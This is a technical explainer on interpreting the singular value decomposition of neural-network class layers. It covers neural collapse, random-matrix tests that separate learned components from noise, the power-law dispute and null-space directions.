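For example, suppose there are two groups of classes, animals (cat and dog) and vehicles (car and truck), with one image per class and similarities of 0.6 within a group and 0.2 between groups. A linear network that reproduces the one-hot labels must map these partly similar images to orthogonal outputs, so it must amplify the smallest differences most. The singular values of its pixel-to-output matrix are 1/√1.2 = 0.91 for animals vs. vehicles and 1/√0.4 = 1.58 for cat vs. dog. The left singular vectors are still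 contrasts that a person would name, but the finer one now ranks higher. So even where the linear theory holds, it gives stronger support to the idea that singular vectors follow groups of classes than to the idea that the top ones are the broadest.

### Neural collapse and equally spaced rows

Papyan, Han and Donoho reported a different end state in 2020. They kept training classifiers that already labelled every training image correctly, and found four tendencies that they named neural collapse. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) summarise them in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*. The feature vectors of each class gather around their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart. The rows of the class layer line up with these averages. Finally, the classifier comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to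 the image's feature vector.

The equally spaced arrangement is called a simplex. With three classes, the rows point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, and with four they point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For C classes, the cosine between any two rows is −1/(C − 1), which is −0.33 for four classes and about −0.001 for a thousand.

The singular values follow from the Gram matrix. For rows in this arrangement,

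WWᵀ = α² (I − 11ᵀ/C)

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of C ones, so that 11ᵀ is a square table of ones. Multiplying a pattern u by the part in brackets subtracts the average of u's entries from each entry:

(I − 11ᵀ/C) u = u − (average of u) 1

If the entries of u add up to zero, u is an eigenvector of WWᵀ with eigenvalue α². If the entries are all equal, WWᵀu is zero. The vectors whose entries add up to zero form a space of C − 1 dimensions, so the class layer has C − 1 singular values equal to α and one equal to zero.

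*Spectral Superposition* (2026) shows that a set of vectors forms a simplex if and only if its Gram matrix has these two eigenspaces, where the all-equal pattern has eigenvalue zero and all patterns orthogonal to it share one other eigenvalue. A class layer's singular values, together with the pattern whose singular value is zero, are therefore enough to determine whether its rows are equally spaced.

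This tie between the singular values makes the individual singular vectors arbitrary, as any tie does. With four classes, the pattern that separates animals from vehicles is a valid left singular vector, but so is any other unit-length pattern whose entries sum to zero. With a thousand classes, there are 999 dimensions to choose from. An analyst could sort the entries of such a vector, find a few dogs near the top and name the vector after them, but the grouping would be accidental. Every row would still be an excellent prototype of its class, so evidence that rows are good prototypes doesn't show that singular vectors are meaningful.

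The bias changes this structure only slightly. In the squared-error model that Massion and colleagues analyse, a class layer without a bias ends up with perpendicular rows instead of a simplex, and all C singular values are equal. Changing the penalty on the bias moves the solution between these two arrangements. Apart from the overall scale, this changes only the singular value of the all-equal pattern, which softmax ignores.

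The same model shows why this theory and the linear one disagree. It's called the unconstrained features model because it treats each image's feature vector as free numbers that training can adjust. It leaves out the pixels and the earlier layers, so a cat can't resemble a dog more than it resembles a truck. Massion and colleagues also show that rotating the label vectors in such a model rotates the optimal W with them but leaves the class averages unchanged. The left singular vectors are therefore closely tied to those of the table of labels, and for one-hot labels that table is the identity matrix, which has no preferred directions. In the linear theory, by contrast, the similarities between inputs are fixed from the start and shape everything the network learns. Real networks fall between these extremes because their features are flexible but must be computed from pixels.

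### When to expect equal spacing

*The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) points out that the arrangement derived in theory depends on the constraints, the regularisation, the model of the features and the distribution of the classes. Three conditions matter most for image classifiers.

**Class balance.** The basic theory assumes that every class has equally many training images. *Space Alignment Matters* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2025) reports that when a few classes dominate, the rows of rare classes become nearly identical, and rows in general no longer line up with their class averages. In the SVD, two nearly identical rows produce a contrast with a very small singular value. A small singular value can therefore indicate that the network saw few examples of either class, rather than that the classes look alike.

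**Length of training.** Complete collapse occurs late in training, when the training error is zero and the loss is still falling, but the trend starts earlier. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) took an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and subtracted the average training feature from each image's features. These centered features clustered around the row of the predicted class well before complete collapse. The clustering was weaker in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

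**Number of classes.** C equally spaced rows form a simplex, which needs C − 1 dimensions. 1000 such rows fit in ResNet-50, which has 2048 features, but not in ResNet-34, which has 512. The 21,841 rows of an ImageNet-21K class layer can't fit either. For this reason among others, the theory doesn't strictly cover the networks that Méndez and colleagues use, so they rely on their cosine experiment.

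Even if all three conditions hold, a simplex isn't guaranteed. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that, in recent models of regularised deep networks, the full arrangement need not be the best solution, given such networks' tendency towards low rank. Heyden and colleagues measured the cosine between rows and class averages in five architectures on a set of animal images. It was close to 1 in architectures designed to enforce alignment and lower in others.

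In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) measured how many directions trained networks use by collecting the logits of many images in a matrix and counting its singular values above a small threshold. Under neural collapse, this count would be C − 1. They compared ordinary training with training that starts from unusually small logits, which has the same effect as dividing the logits by a large number before softmax.

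| Data | Network | Predicted (C − 1) | Ordinary training | Small initial logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 99 | 99 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 99 | 99 | 72 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet-50 | 99 | 99 | 27 |
| ImageNet, 1000 classes | ResNet-34 | 999 | 512 | 122 |
| ImageNet, 1000 classes | ResNet-50 | 999 | 947 | 128 |

Ordinary training gives the predicted count on the smaller tasks and comes close with ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. The 512 for ResNet-34 is simply its number of features. When the initial logits are small, the count still matches the prediction on CIFAR-10, but it is lower than predicted on CIFAR-100 and much lower on ImageNet, even though the final accuracy can be comparable.

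Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the drop to what happens early in training. Small logits give every class nearly the same probability, so the network can reduce its loss only by making the logits larger. The logits can grow fastest when the leading singular vectors of the weights line up with those of the features in several layers at once. The few components that line up first then grow much faster than the rest. In a small network of dense layers trained on CIFAR-10, one singular value grew first and two more followed around the eighth pass through the data. This resembles the stages in the linear theory, but the experiment doesn't show whether the early components represent broad distinctions between classes.

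They also prove that logits of rank two can be enough for softmax to produce outputs of full rank, however many classes there are. Two dimensions can also be enough for correct classification. If the rows all have the same length and point in different directions around a circle, a feature vector pointing in the same direction as one row has its largest inner product with that row. Equal spacing keeps the classes as far apart as possible, but correct classification doesn't require it.

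None of these counts shows whether the singular vectors of a class layer are arbitrary. A count of 99 is consistent with 99 equal singular values or 99 very different ones. A low count can also come from either the weights or the features, because the logits are the product of the two. If the images' features occupy only 128 dimensions, the logits have rank 128 at most, even if W has full rank. Deciding between the theories would require the singular values of W in the same networks and a check on whether the singular vectors are stable.

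### Small deviations from equal spacing

Exact equality is an idealisation, and what happens near it is more relevant to trained networks. Suppose the rows are almost equally spaced, so that

WWᵀ = α² (I − 11ᵀ/C) + E

where E is a table of small deviations. The first term treats all patterns that add up to zero alike. So among these patterns, E alone decides which ones are the eigenvectors (leaving aside a slight mixing with the all-equal pattern). If E is noise from the random start of training, the left singular vectors are noise too. If E contains leftover similarities, such as a cat row slightly closer to the dog row than to the truck row, the singular vectors can follow real groups of classes even though the singular values differ by only a few per cent.

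In a perfect simplex, every row is equally far from every other, so no class has nearest neighbours. The bicycle and motorcycle rows in the plot by Wu and colleagues could be neighbours by chance. But Méndez and colleagues found that the neighbours of rows agree with the neighbours of class names across 1000 classes, so the deviations from equal spacing in that network are related to what the classes are. Both methods depend mainly on which rows are nearest, so they give little information about the size of the deviations. Equal spacing was also impossible in the network of Méndez and colleagues.

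This makes it plausible that the left singular vectors of such layers contain some class structure, but it doesn't show that any particular vector does. Nearby rows constrain the Gram matrix as a whole, and many different sets of singular vectors are compatible with the same few nearest neighbours. A more direct check would be to train the same network several times from different random starts and compare the left singular vectors. Each entry refers to the same class in every run, so the vectors can be compared entry by entry, up to a sign. Where several singular values are close together, it is fairer to compare the spaces that their vectors span. Splitting the features into two halves, the check modelled on Eckart and Young's suggestion, needs only one trained network but compares smaller matrices.

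### Class scores that depend on other classes' scores

The logits of different classes can be related more closely than neighbouring rows suggest. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories*, found that one can sometimes replace the logit of an ImageNet class with a weighted sum of three or four others and hardly change the classifier. They call this a neural dependency. In ResNet-50, for example, the logit of the great egret is approximately

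0.573 × ostrich + 0.363 × blue heron + 0.314 × spoonbill + 0.026 × white stork

with a relative error of 6.8%. When they put this sum in place of the egret logit, the network still recognised 92% of the egret images, exactly as before. In ResNet-18, they replaced the jellyfish logit with a combination of four others, among them electric ray, nautilus and sea anemone. That was less accurate: the relative error was 18.7%, and the share of jellyfish images that the network recognised fell from 84% to 72%.

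The share of recognised images is the stricter measure, because most images in a collection of 1000 classes show no egret, and a formula can predict a low egret score for them without containing any information about egrets. With equally spaced rows, fully collapsed features and no biases, the substitution would fail on every egret image. The four other birds would all get the same slightly negative logit, and their weighted sum would be even lower because the weights add up to about 1.28. The substitution works in ResNet-50, which is evidence against complete collapse in that network.

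To find the weights, Feng and colleagues fix the coefficient of the target class at −1 and look for coefficients θ that minimise

average of (θᵀz)² + λ (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

where z is the vector of logits for an image. The first term is small if the combination nearly cancels out for most images. The second penalises the sizes of the coefficients and sets most of them exactly to zero, which is why only a few classes remain.

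The connection to the SVD is through the first term, which equals θᵀKθ, where K is the table of average products between pairs of logits. Without the penalty, the smallest possible error for class *i* is

1 / (q₁[i]²/λ₁ + q₂[i]²/λ₂ + …)

where q₁, q₂, … are the eigenvectors of K and λ₁, λ₂, … its eigenvalues (a different λ from the penalty). A class is therefore easy to predict from the others if it has a large entry in an eigenvector with a very small eigenvalue. If there are no biases, and the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, K is the Gram matrix of the rows up to a scale factor, and these eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of W. Under those conditions, the components at the bottom of the ranking are the ones that reveal redundant classes. In a real network, K also depends on which features tend to occur together, so a dependency can exist even if W has no small singular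 values.

Approximating the egret's logit from those of four birds seems reasonable, though few people would expect the ostrich to have the largest weight. In a small transformer, the logit for the komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, depends partly on the logit for "swab", presumably because a mop looks similar. Feng and colleagues deliberately chose some peculiar cases, so the examples don't show how common such cases are. Still, classes with strongly related scores need not be similar in meaning. This matters when naming a left singular vector after the classes at its two ends.

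Dependencies also exist between networks that share no weights. Feng and colleagues predicted ResNet-50's hamster logit from the broccoli, corn and guinea pig logits of Swin-T, a transformer trained separately on the same images. When they replaced the original logit with this prediction, the accuracy they report for the class fell from 49.2% to 49.0%, and the share of hamster images the network recognised fell from 100% to 94%. ResNet-50's class layer can't be the source of a relationship with another network's scores, so at least part of it must come from what the two networks share, such as their training images and labels.

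## Telling learned components from random ones

A network starts training with random weights, and a random matrix also has an SVD. Before training, a class layer of VGG-16's shape has 1000 singular values, the largest about three times the smallest, even though none of its components has been learned. Training changes the matrix, but much of the initial randomness can survive. Researchers therefore use random matrix theory to work out what the SVD of a purely random matrix should look like, then search the trained matrix for components that don't fit that pattern.

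### Tests on singular values

Take a random matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is at most *n*, and let its entries be independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

s_min = σ(√n − √m) and s_max = σ(√n + √m)

and the Marchenko–Pastur distribution gives their density in this range:

p(s) = √[(s_max² − s²)(s² − s_min²)] / (π m σ² s)

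If a 1000 × 4096 matrix has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its singular values range from about 32σ to 96σ. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, they range from zero to 128σ, and their density is a quarter circle. Strong learned components should appear as singular values above the upper end of the range.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, examined a network with three hidden dense layers of 512 neurons each that they had trained on CIFAR-10. After training, most singular values of the second layer still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve, and some larger ones lay beyond its edge. The theory predicts the curve for the untrained layer without any fitting, but they had to fit σ and the upper edge to the data for the trained layer, so the agreement there is weaker evidence of randomness.

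The gaps between neighbouring singular values allow a test with fewer assumptions. The density of the values depends on the type of random matrix, but the distribution of the gaps is the same for a wide range of types. One first rescales the values so that the average gap is 1 everywhere in the spectrum. In a random matrix, the density of a gap *g* is then close to

p(g) = (πg/2) exp(−πg²/4)

which is zero at g = 0. Neighbouring singular values seem to repel each other: only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with 9.5% for points scattered independently along a line.

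Thamm and colleagues compared the gaps with this formula in all three dense layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 (a deeper version of VGG-16). They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the prediction is correct. The p-values for the nine layers ranged from 0.16 to 0.92, so no layer deviated significantly from the formula. A related test over longer stretches of the spectrum also showed only small deviations in AlexNet and VGG-19.

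Thamm and colleagues conclude that most of the weights are still random. A handful of learned components among thousands of random ones would hardly change the distribution of the gaps between singular values, so these results show that the layers contain a large random-looking part but not which components belong to it. Identifying those components requires looking at the singular vectors.

### Tests on singular vectors

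A singular vector of a large random matrix has no preferred direction. If it has *m* entries and length one, its entries approximately follow a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, called the Porter–Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues again used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each singular vector on the shorter side of the matrix with this distribution, then averaged the p-values over neighbouring components. A low p-value suggests that training has shaped the vector.

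They also computed the inverse participation ratio, which measures how far a vector is concentrated on a few entries:

IPR(v) = v[1]⁴ + v[2]⁴ + … + v[m]⁴

The inverse participation ratio of a singular vector with m entries is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 1/m if all entries have the same size. For a random vector it is about 3/m. In a class layer with 1000 rows, a random left singular vector has a ratio of about 0.003, and an even contrast between two classes has a ratio of 0.5. An even contrast between 500 animals and 500 objects has a ratio of 0.001, which is lower than that of a random vector. Someone looking only for high ratios would miss this broad contrast, but a test of whether the entries follow a Gaussian distribution would easily detect it, because the entries take only two values.

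On both measures, the vectors for small and medium singular values in the first dense layers of AlexNet and VGG-19 looked random, but those for the largest values did not.

In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, the same group (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) estimated where the change occurs, using a network with hidden layers of 1024, 512 and 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10. They first corrected the Gaussian test because a singular vector's fixed length means its entries are not quite independent. In the first hidden layer, the averaged p-values fell clearly below those of random vectors for singular values above 2.3, which made up 14.3% of the layer's singular values. The Marchenko–Pastur fit gave a similar boundary of about 2.

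The vectors with small singular values often had higher p-values than expected for random vectors. Staats and colleagues explain this as an effect of the learned components on the vectors that contain only noise, which must be orthogonal to them. The entries of the learned vectors tend to have averages away from zero, so vectors orthogonal to them have averages closer to zero than chance would give. When they added ten such components to a random matrix, the average p-value rose from about 0.5 to 0.71.

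### Removing components

If the random-looking components contain nothing useful, a network should work without them. Staats and colleagues tested this by removing singular values from one layer step by step, smallest first, and measuring accuracy. In their small networks, accuracy held up until only the largest singular values were left. The same was true of AlexNet's second dense layer and VGG-19's class layer.

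The networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels shuffled all reached 100% accuracy on their training labels. They could fit the wrongly labelled images only by memorising them, because no general rule leads from those images to their labels. With 40% of the labels shuffled, accuracy on new images fell from 57% to about 41%.

Memorising labels required more singular values than learning the general rule. In a small convolutional network trained on correct labels, Staats and colleagues could remove about 90% of the singular values of one convolutional layer before training accuracy dropped sharply. When all labels were random, they could remove only about 30%. They conclude that the largest singular values encode the rule, while intermediate ones store much of what the network memorised.

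This also shows a weakness of the Gaussian test. The vectors of the intermediate components looked random even though the network needed them to reproduce the wrong labels. A component that looks random may therefore still contain learned information, at least when that information is irregular, like a list of exceptions.

If memorised errors are in the middle of the spectrum, removing that part should improve accuracy on new images. In networks trained with 40% of labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values in the hidden layers improved accuracy by up to 2.5%. Staats and colleagues gained up to 6% in some networks by also reducing the largest singular values, which noise tends to inflate. Test accuracy did not improve for the pretrained VGG-19, whose training labels had not been deliberately shuffled.

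The method also failed on heavily overfitted networks. Staats and colleagues trained some networks for 500 passes through the data instead of 100, long after the networks had fitted every training label. Removing singular values from these networks never improved their accuracy, which began to fall earlier than in those trained for 100 passes. The researchers suspect the extra training mixed information and noise so thoroughly that no clear boundary remained between them.

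### Learned changes that look random

A simple model shows how a learned component can disappear in the noise. Suppose the trained matrix is the sum of a matrix with a few learned components and a matrix of independent random entries. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, use a theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi that predicts the SVD of such a sum for very large matrices. The formulas are simplest for a square matrix, with units chosen so that the singular values of the noise end at 2. A learned component of strength θ > 1 then produces

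observed singular value = θ + 1/θ

(cosine between observed and learned singular vectors)² = 1 − 1/θ²

If θ is 1 or less, there is no singular value above the edge, and the learned direction is spread over many random-looking components.

A component with θ = 2 has an observed singular value of 2.5, well above the edge, but its singular vectors are still 30 degrees away from the learned ones. With θ = 1.25, the observed value is 2.05 and the angle is 53 degrees. A component just above the edge can therefore reflect learning even though its singular vectors are mostly noise, so it is better to start naming components with those far above the edge.

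The formulas are accurate for matrices of realistic size. Nishikawa and colleagues added two known components to random matrices as small as 100 × 200, and the predicted squared cosines were within 0.001 of the measured averages. It is less certain whether the noise in a trained network is independent of what the network has learned.

Many weak changes can also add up to useful learning. In "lazy" learning, a network's weights barely move from their random starting values. Thamm and colleagues produced this by multiplying the logits by five before softmax and scaling down the loss to match, so that tiny changes in the weights were enough to fit the data. The lazy network recognised 50.4% of the test images, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary one. Its second hidden layer looked random in every test, but restoring that layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned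 something that the tests did not detect.

Their remedy is to analyse the difference between the final and initial weights. In the lazy network, this difference still had a random bulk, but it also had some large singular values with clearly non-random vectors. The method requires a copy of the initial weights, which is usually not supplied with downloadable networks.

A random component can matter even if training never changed it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, froze the first two layers of a CIFAR-10 network at their initial values and trained only the later ones. The network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when they trained every layer. They then removed small singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80% of the sum of singular values was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the accuracy of the one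 with frozen layers fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to use the outputs of those particular random weights, so they depended on details that contained no learned information.

"Random" and "unused" are different properties, and establishing each takes a different experiment. No statistical test can always tell learned weights from random ones. Thamm and colleagues point out that if a network learns to imitate a network with random weights, a perfect copy will look random too, even though all its weights were learned. The tests work on image classifiers because the rules these networks learn seem to take up relatively few strong components.

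### The dispute over power laws

Martin and Mahoney argue in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* that the learned part of the spectrum can be separated from a random bulk only in small or old networks. They studied the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values up to a scale factor. In a dense layer of LeNet5, a digit recogniser from the 1990s, the bulk ended at about 3.5, and a few separate eigenvalues lay between about 5 and 25. In AlexNet's first dense layer, the bulk had no visible edge and faded into a long tail.

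Martin and Mahoney describe such tails with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α). If α = 3, for example, a quarter of the eigenvalues above any value *x* in the tail are also above 2*x*. Because this fraction is the same for every *x*, there is no natural point at which large eigenvalues begin, and any cut-off between signal and noise is a matter of choice. Martin and Mahoney also trained a small version of AlexNet with different batch sizes. As they reduced the batch size from 500 images to 2, the spectra of the network's dense layers changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and its accuracy on new images improved.

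Thamm and colleagues agree that the tails are heavy but dispute that they follow a power law. On a graph of the cumulative distribution with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, so they measured how the slope changes along the tail. In VGG-19's class layer, the exponent was about one for intermediate values and about two for the largest. They also fitted power laws to eight layers and tested the fits:

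| Network | Layer | p-value of the power law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | first dense | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet | second dense | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet | class layer | 0.999 | not rejected |
| VGG-19 | first dense | 0.0011 | rejected |
| VGG-19 | second dense | 0.0007 | rejected |
| VGG-19 | class layer | 0.059 | a power law with an exponential cut-off fits better |
| Small dense network | second dense | 0.0019 | rejected |
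| Small convolutional network | second convolutional | 0.963 | not rejected |

The power law did better in the two class layers than in the hidden dense layers. But class layers have only 1000 eigenvalues, compared with 4096 in each hidden layer, and any distribution is harder to reject with fewer data points. Thamm and colleagues conclude that the fitted exponent is a useful summary of a spectrum but not a genuine property of its tail.

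The exponent is still in use. *Diffract* (2026) estimates it for language models and cites the warning in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* that the usual fitting method works only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. Other work has moved away from pure power laws. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026), Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, model the spectrum with a distribution that has an exponential cut-off.

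Wilson and colleagues also derive a measure of quality that needs only the class layer's singular values. Apart from a constant, it is half the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of their squares divided by the geometric mean of their squares. It is lowest when all the singular values are equal, as they are for the perpendicular rows in one of the neural-collapse models. Across many ImageNet networks from PyTorch's collection, lower values were associated with higher accuracy (rank correlation −0.71). The relationship disappeared in vision transformers and in networks that, like VGG-16, randomly switch off features before the class layer during training.

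Whether the tail of the singular values follows a power law does not determine which singular vectors training has shaped, so the dispute has limited importance for interpreting components. But if the tail has no natural scale, a cut-off based on singular values alone is hard to justify, and the Gaussian test and truncation become more important.

### Where to put the cut-off

Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of finding the upper edge of the noise. One fits a Marchenko–Pastur distribution to the middle 60% of the singular values, and the other fits it to a smoothed curve of the whole spectrum. They chose types of network in which Thamm and colleagues had rejected the power law. They also added a small margin to the edge, because the largest singular value of a finite random matrix fluctuates. The table gives the number of singular values above each method's cut-off, for networks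 trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10. The AlexNet here has smaller dense layers than the original.

| Layer | Singular values | Above cut-off, MNIST | Above cut-off, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, first layer | 1024 | 51 or 47 | 226 or 260 |
| Dense network, second layer | 512 | 20 or 17 | 95 or 112 |
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 1024 | 10 or 10 | 10 or 10 |

The two methods mostly agree, and accuracy after truncation was similar with either. The network and data make a much bigger difference. In AlexNet's first dense layer, the number of components above the cut-off equals the number of classes in both data sets, though this doesn't mean that each component belongs to one class. Staats and colleagues found that 14.3% of singular values had non-random vectors in a network with the same layer sizes as the dense network here. On the same data set, 22% to 25%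 of the first layer's values are above the cut-off in this dense network. The training and the test both differed, so the boundary depends on more than the architecture.

Even a carefully estimated cut-off can remove something useful. In one MNIST network, Nishikawa and colleagues removed all the singular values within the range expected from noise, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%. That loss may be acceptable for compression, but an explanation of the network based only on the remaining components would leave out something that affects about one image in 25.

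### Important components at the bottom of the spectrum

Truncation is based on assuming that the smallest singular values matter least. *Small Singular Values Matter* challenges this for language models. Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia, a transformer, into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time. In two types of matrix, removing the smallest tenth damaged the model's predictions more than removing some of the middle groups. These matrices also had singular values below the Marchenko–Pastur range, so training had moved components out of that range at both ends.

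Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT, another language model, had little effect on its final accuracy when done before further training to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing them after that training caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

Staats and colleagues suggest that whether the smallest singular values carry learned information depends partly on the matrix's shape. In a random matrix that isn't square, even the smallest singular value is well above zero, so training can suppress a direction by reducing its singular value. This could happen in the class layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are all far from square. Neural collapse, for example, reduces the singular value of the all-equal pattern to zero. But shape can't be the whole explanation, because Thamm and colleagues found non-random vectors at the bottom of the spectrum of a square matrix, in a CIFAR-10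 network whose weights had moved unusually far during training. For image classifiers, it is therefore worth testing both ends of the spectrum before discarding either.

### Small matrices and the ten-row class layer

All these tests compare a matrix with theoretical predictions for very large matrices, so they need many singular values. For small matrices, truncation is more practical. Oriekhov, Bergkamp and colleagues used it in *Why is topology hard to learn?* (2025) on a classifier that assigns a chain of atoms to one of four phases of matter, based on a 56 × 56 grid of numbers describing the chain's quantum states. The first layer has 12 neurons and therefore 12 singular values, too few to fit a noise distribution. The full network was 99.7% accurate, and keeping only the three or four largest singular values of the first layer was enough for 99% accuracy.

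The corresponding right singular vectors can be drawn as images that show which parts of the grid the layer uses. But such reduced networks failed when the researchers added disorder to the chains. In clean chains, many individual numbers in the grid rise or fall steadily with the quantity that determines the phase, so the classifier can use them as a shortcut. Truncation correctly found the main components, which were certainly learned, but the classifier had not learned the physical property that defines the phases.

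A class layer for CIFAR-10 or MNIST has ten rows, so it has at most ten singular values and nine gaps between them to compare with theory. Each left singular vector has ten entries. With so few, the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects randomness at the 5% level only if the cumulative distributions differ by about 0.41 somewhere. A vector that separates five classes from the other five, with entries of equal size and opposite sign, differs from the Gaussian by only 0.34, so the test would not reject randomness. With 1000 entries, the threshold is about 0.04, and the test would easily reject randomness for the same pattern.

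A ten-row layer also doesn't fit the model of a few learned components in a large random bulk. Telling ten classes apart can require nine components, as it does under neural collapse, so there may be no bulk. In a hidden layer with 1024 neurons, ten learned components would be only about 1% of the spectrum.

Researchers have mostly avoided analyzing class layers with few outputs. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* skips LeNet5's class layer because it has only ten eigenvalues, and Staats and colleagues excluded output layers with ten singular values from their noise filtering. Wilson and colleagues used a convolutional layer instead of the class layer when they studied a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Thamm and colleagues examined a ten-row class layer and described it as always lazy. But they judged laziness by how well a linear approximation in a layer's weights reproduces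 the network's accuracy, and the logits are already linear in the class layer's weights. Their result may therefore be weak evidence of how far those weights moved.

The 1000-row class layers of ImageNet networks are large enough for all the tests. Those of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 passed the gap test with p-values of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.56, which suggests that a large part of each layer still looks random. For ten-class networks, comparing the left singular vectors from several training runs is more informative.

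## Feature directions that the classifier ignores

Some directions in feature space have little or no effect on predictions. Moving an image's feature vector within the null space of the class layer's weight matrix leaves every logit unchanged. Another direction raises all logits equally, which doesn't change the softmax output, and directions with small singular values change the logits only slightly. Most research on these directions aims to detect out-of-distribution images, but it also shows how much information about an image the class layer doesn't use.

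### The null space

Suppose the four-class example had a fourth feature that measured how blurred an image was, and its weight was zero for all four classes. A sharp photo with h = (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and a blurred one with h = (1, 0.5, 0, 7) would get the same logits, and the fourth feature's direction would span the null space of W. In a trained network, the null space usually consists of combinations of features whose effects on every logit cancel out.

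Any feature vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One lies in the null space, and the other lies in the row space, which the right singular vectors with nonzero singular values span. The logits depend only on the row-space part. Like ResNet-50's, any class layer with more features than classes has a null space:

| Network | Features | Classes | Guaranteed dimensions of the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
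| AlexNet, VGG-16 | 4096 | 1000 | 3096 |
| ResNet-50 | 2048 | 1000 | 1048 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1280 | 1000 | 280 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 1000 | 0 |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 1000 | 0 |

MobileNetV2 is a small convolutional network for phones, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that a class layer like ViT-B/16's can preserve everything in the features because it has more rows than columns.

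If a ReLU precedes the class layer, the features can't be negative. Images therefore can't reach every point in the null space, because moving far enough along a direction with both positive and negative entries would make some feature negative.

### The direction that raises all logits equally

If the rows of W are linearly independent, the shortest vector that raises every logit by exactly 1 is

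p = W†1 = (u₁·1/s₁) v₁ + (u₂·1/s₂) v₂ + …

Here **1** is a column of ones, and W† is the pseudoinverse, which reverses W as far as possible by dividing by the singular values. In the two-class example with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), p is (1/3, 1/3). This vector points along the component with the larger singular value, so removing that component left the probabilities unchanged.

With p included, at least 1049 of ResNet-50's 2048 feature dimensions have no effect on its probabilities. That leaves at most 999, just enough to set the differences between 1000 logits.

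Adding the same vector *c* to every row of W also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it adds the same amount, c·h, to every logit. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a numerical check on a random layer with 10 classes and 32 features. Across 100 such changes, each combined with a change of feature coordinates and a compensating change to the weights, no probability moved by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

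The SVD does change. Adding (0, 0, 3) to every row of the original four-class example gives cat (2, 1, 3), dog (2, −1, 3), car (−2, 0, 3.5) and truck (−2, 0, 2.5):

| | Original rows | After adding (0, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 1.41, 0.71 | 6.04, 4, 1.41 |
| Cosine between cat and car | −0.87 | 0.43 |
| Classes with identical rows if we keep two components | car and truck | cat and dog |
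| Class probabilities | – | unchanged for every image |

The new top component's left singular vector, (0.50, 0.50, 0.58, 0.41), is close to the all-equal pattern. The offset accounts for 36 of the component's squared singular value of 36.5, so the component's place at the top is an artefact. The remaining 0.5 comes from the old car-vs.-truck component, which has merged with the offset because both use feature 3. Deleting the top component would remove the artefact but also make car and truck indistinguishable.

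It is safer to subtract the mean row, here (0, 0, 3), from every row before computing the SVD. In this example, that restores the original matrix exactly. In general, centring the rows turns W into (I − 11ᵀ/C) W, where the bracketed matrix is the same as in the formula for equally spaced rows. Every component with a nonzero singular value then has a left singular vector whose entries sum to zero, so the component describes a contrast between classes.

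### Why training doesn't create a common offset

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For one image, the gradient of this loss with respect to row *k* of W is

(pₖ − yₖ) h

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the labels, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero.

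For the cat image with h = (1, 0.5, 0), the factors in front of *h* are −0.281 for cat, 0.265 for dog and 0.008 for each vehicle. A training step moves each row opposite to its gradient, so it adds a multiple of *h* to the cat row and subtracts the same total amount from the other three. This leaves the mean row unchanged.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives from the symmetry of softmax that, for each feature, the sum of its weights over all classes stays constant during training. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax layer has no other independent conserved quantities under idealised, continuous training.

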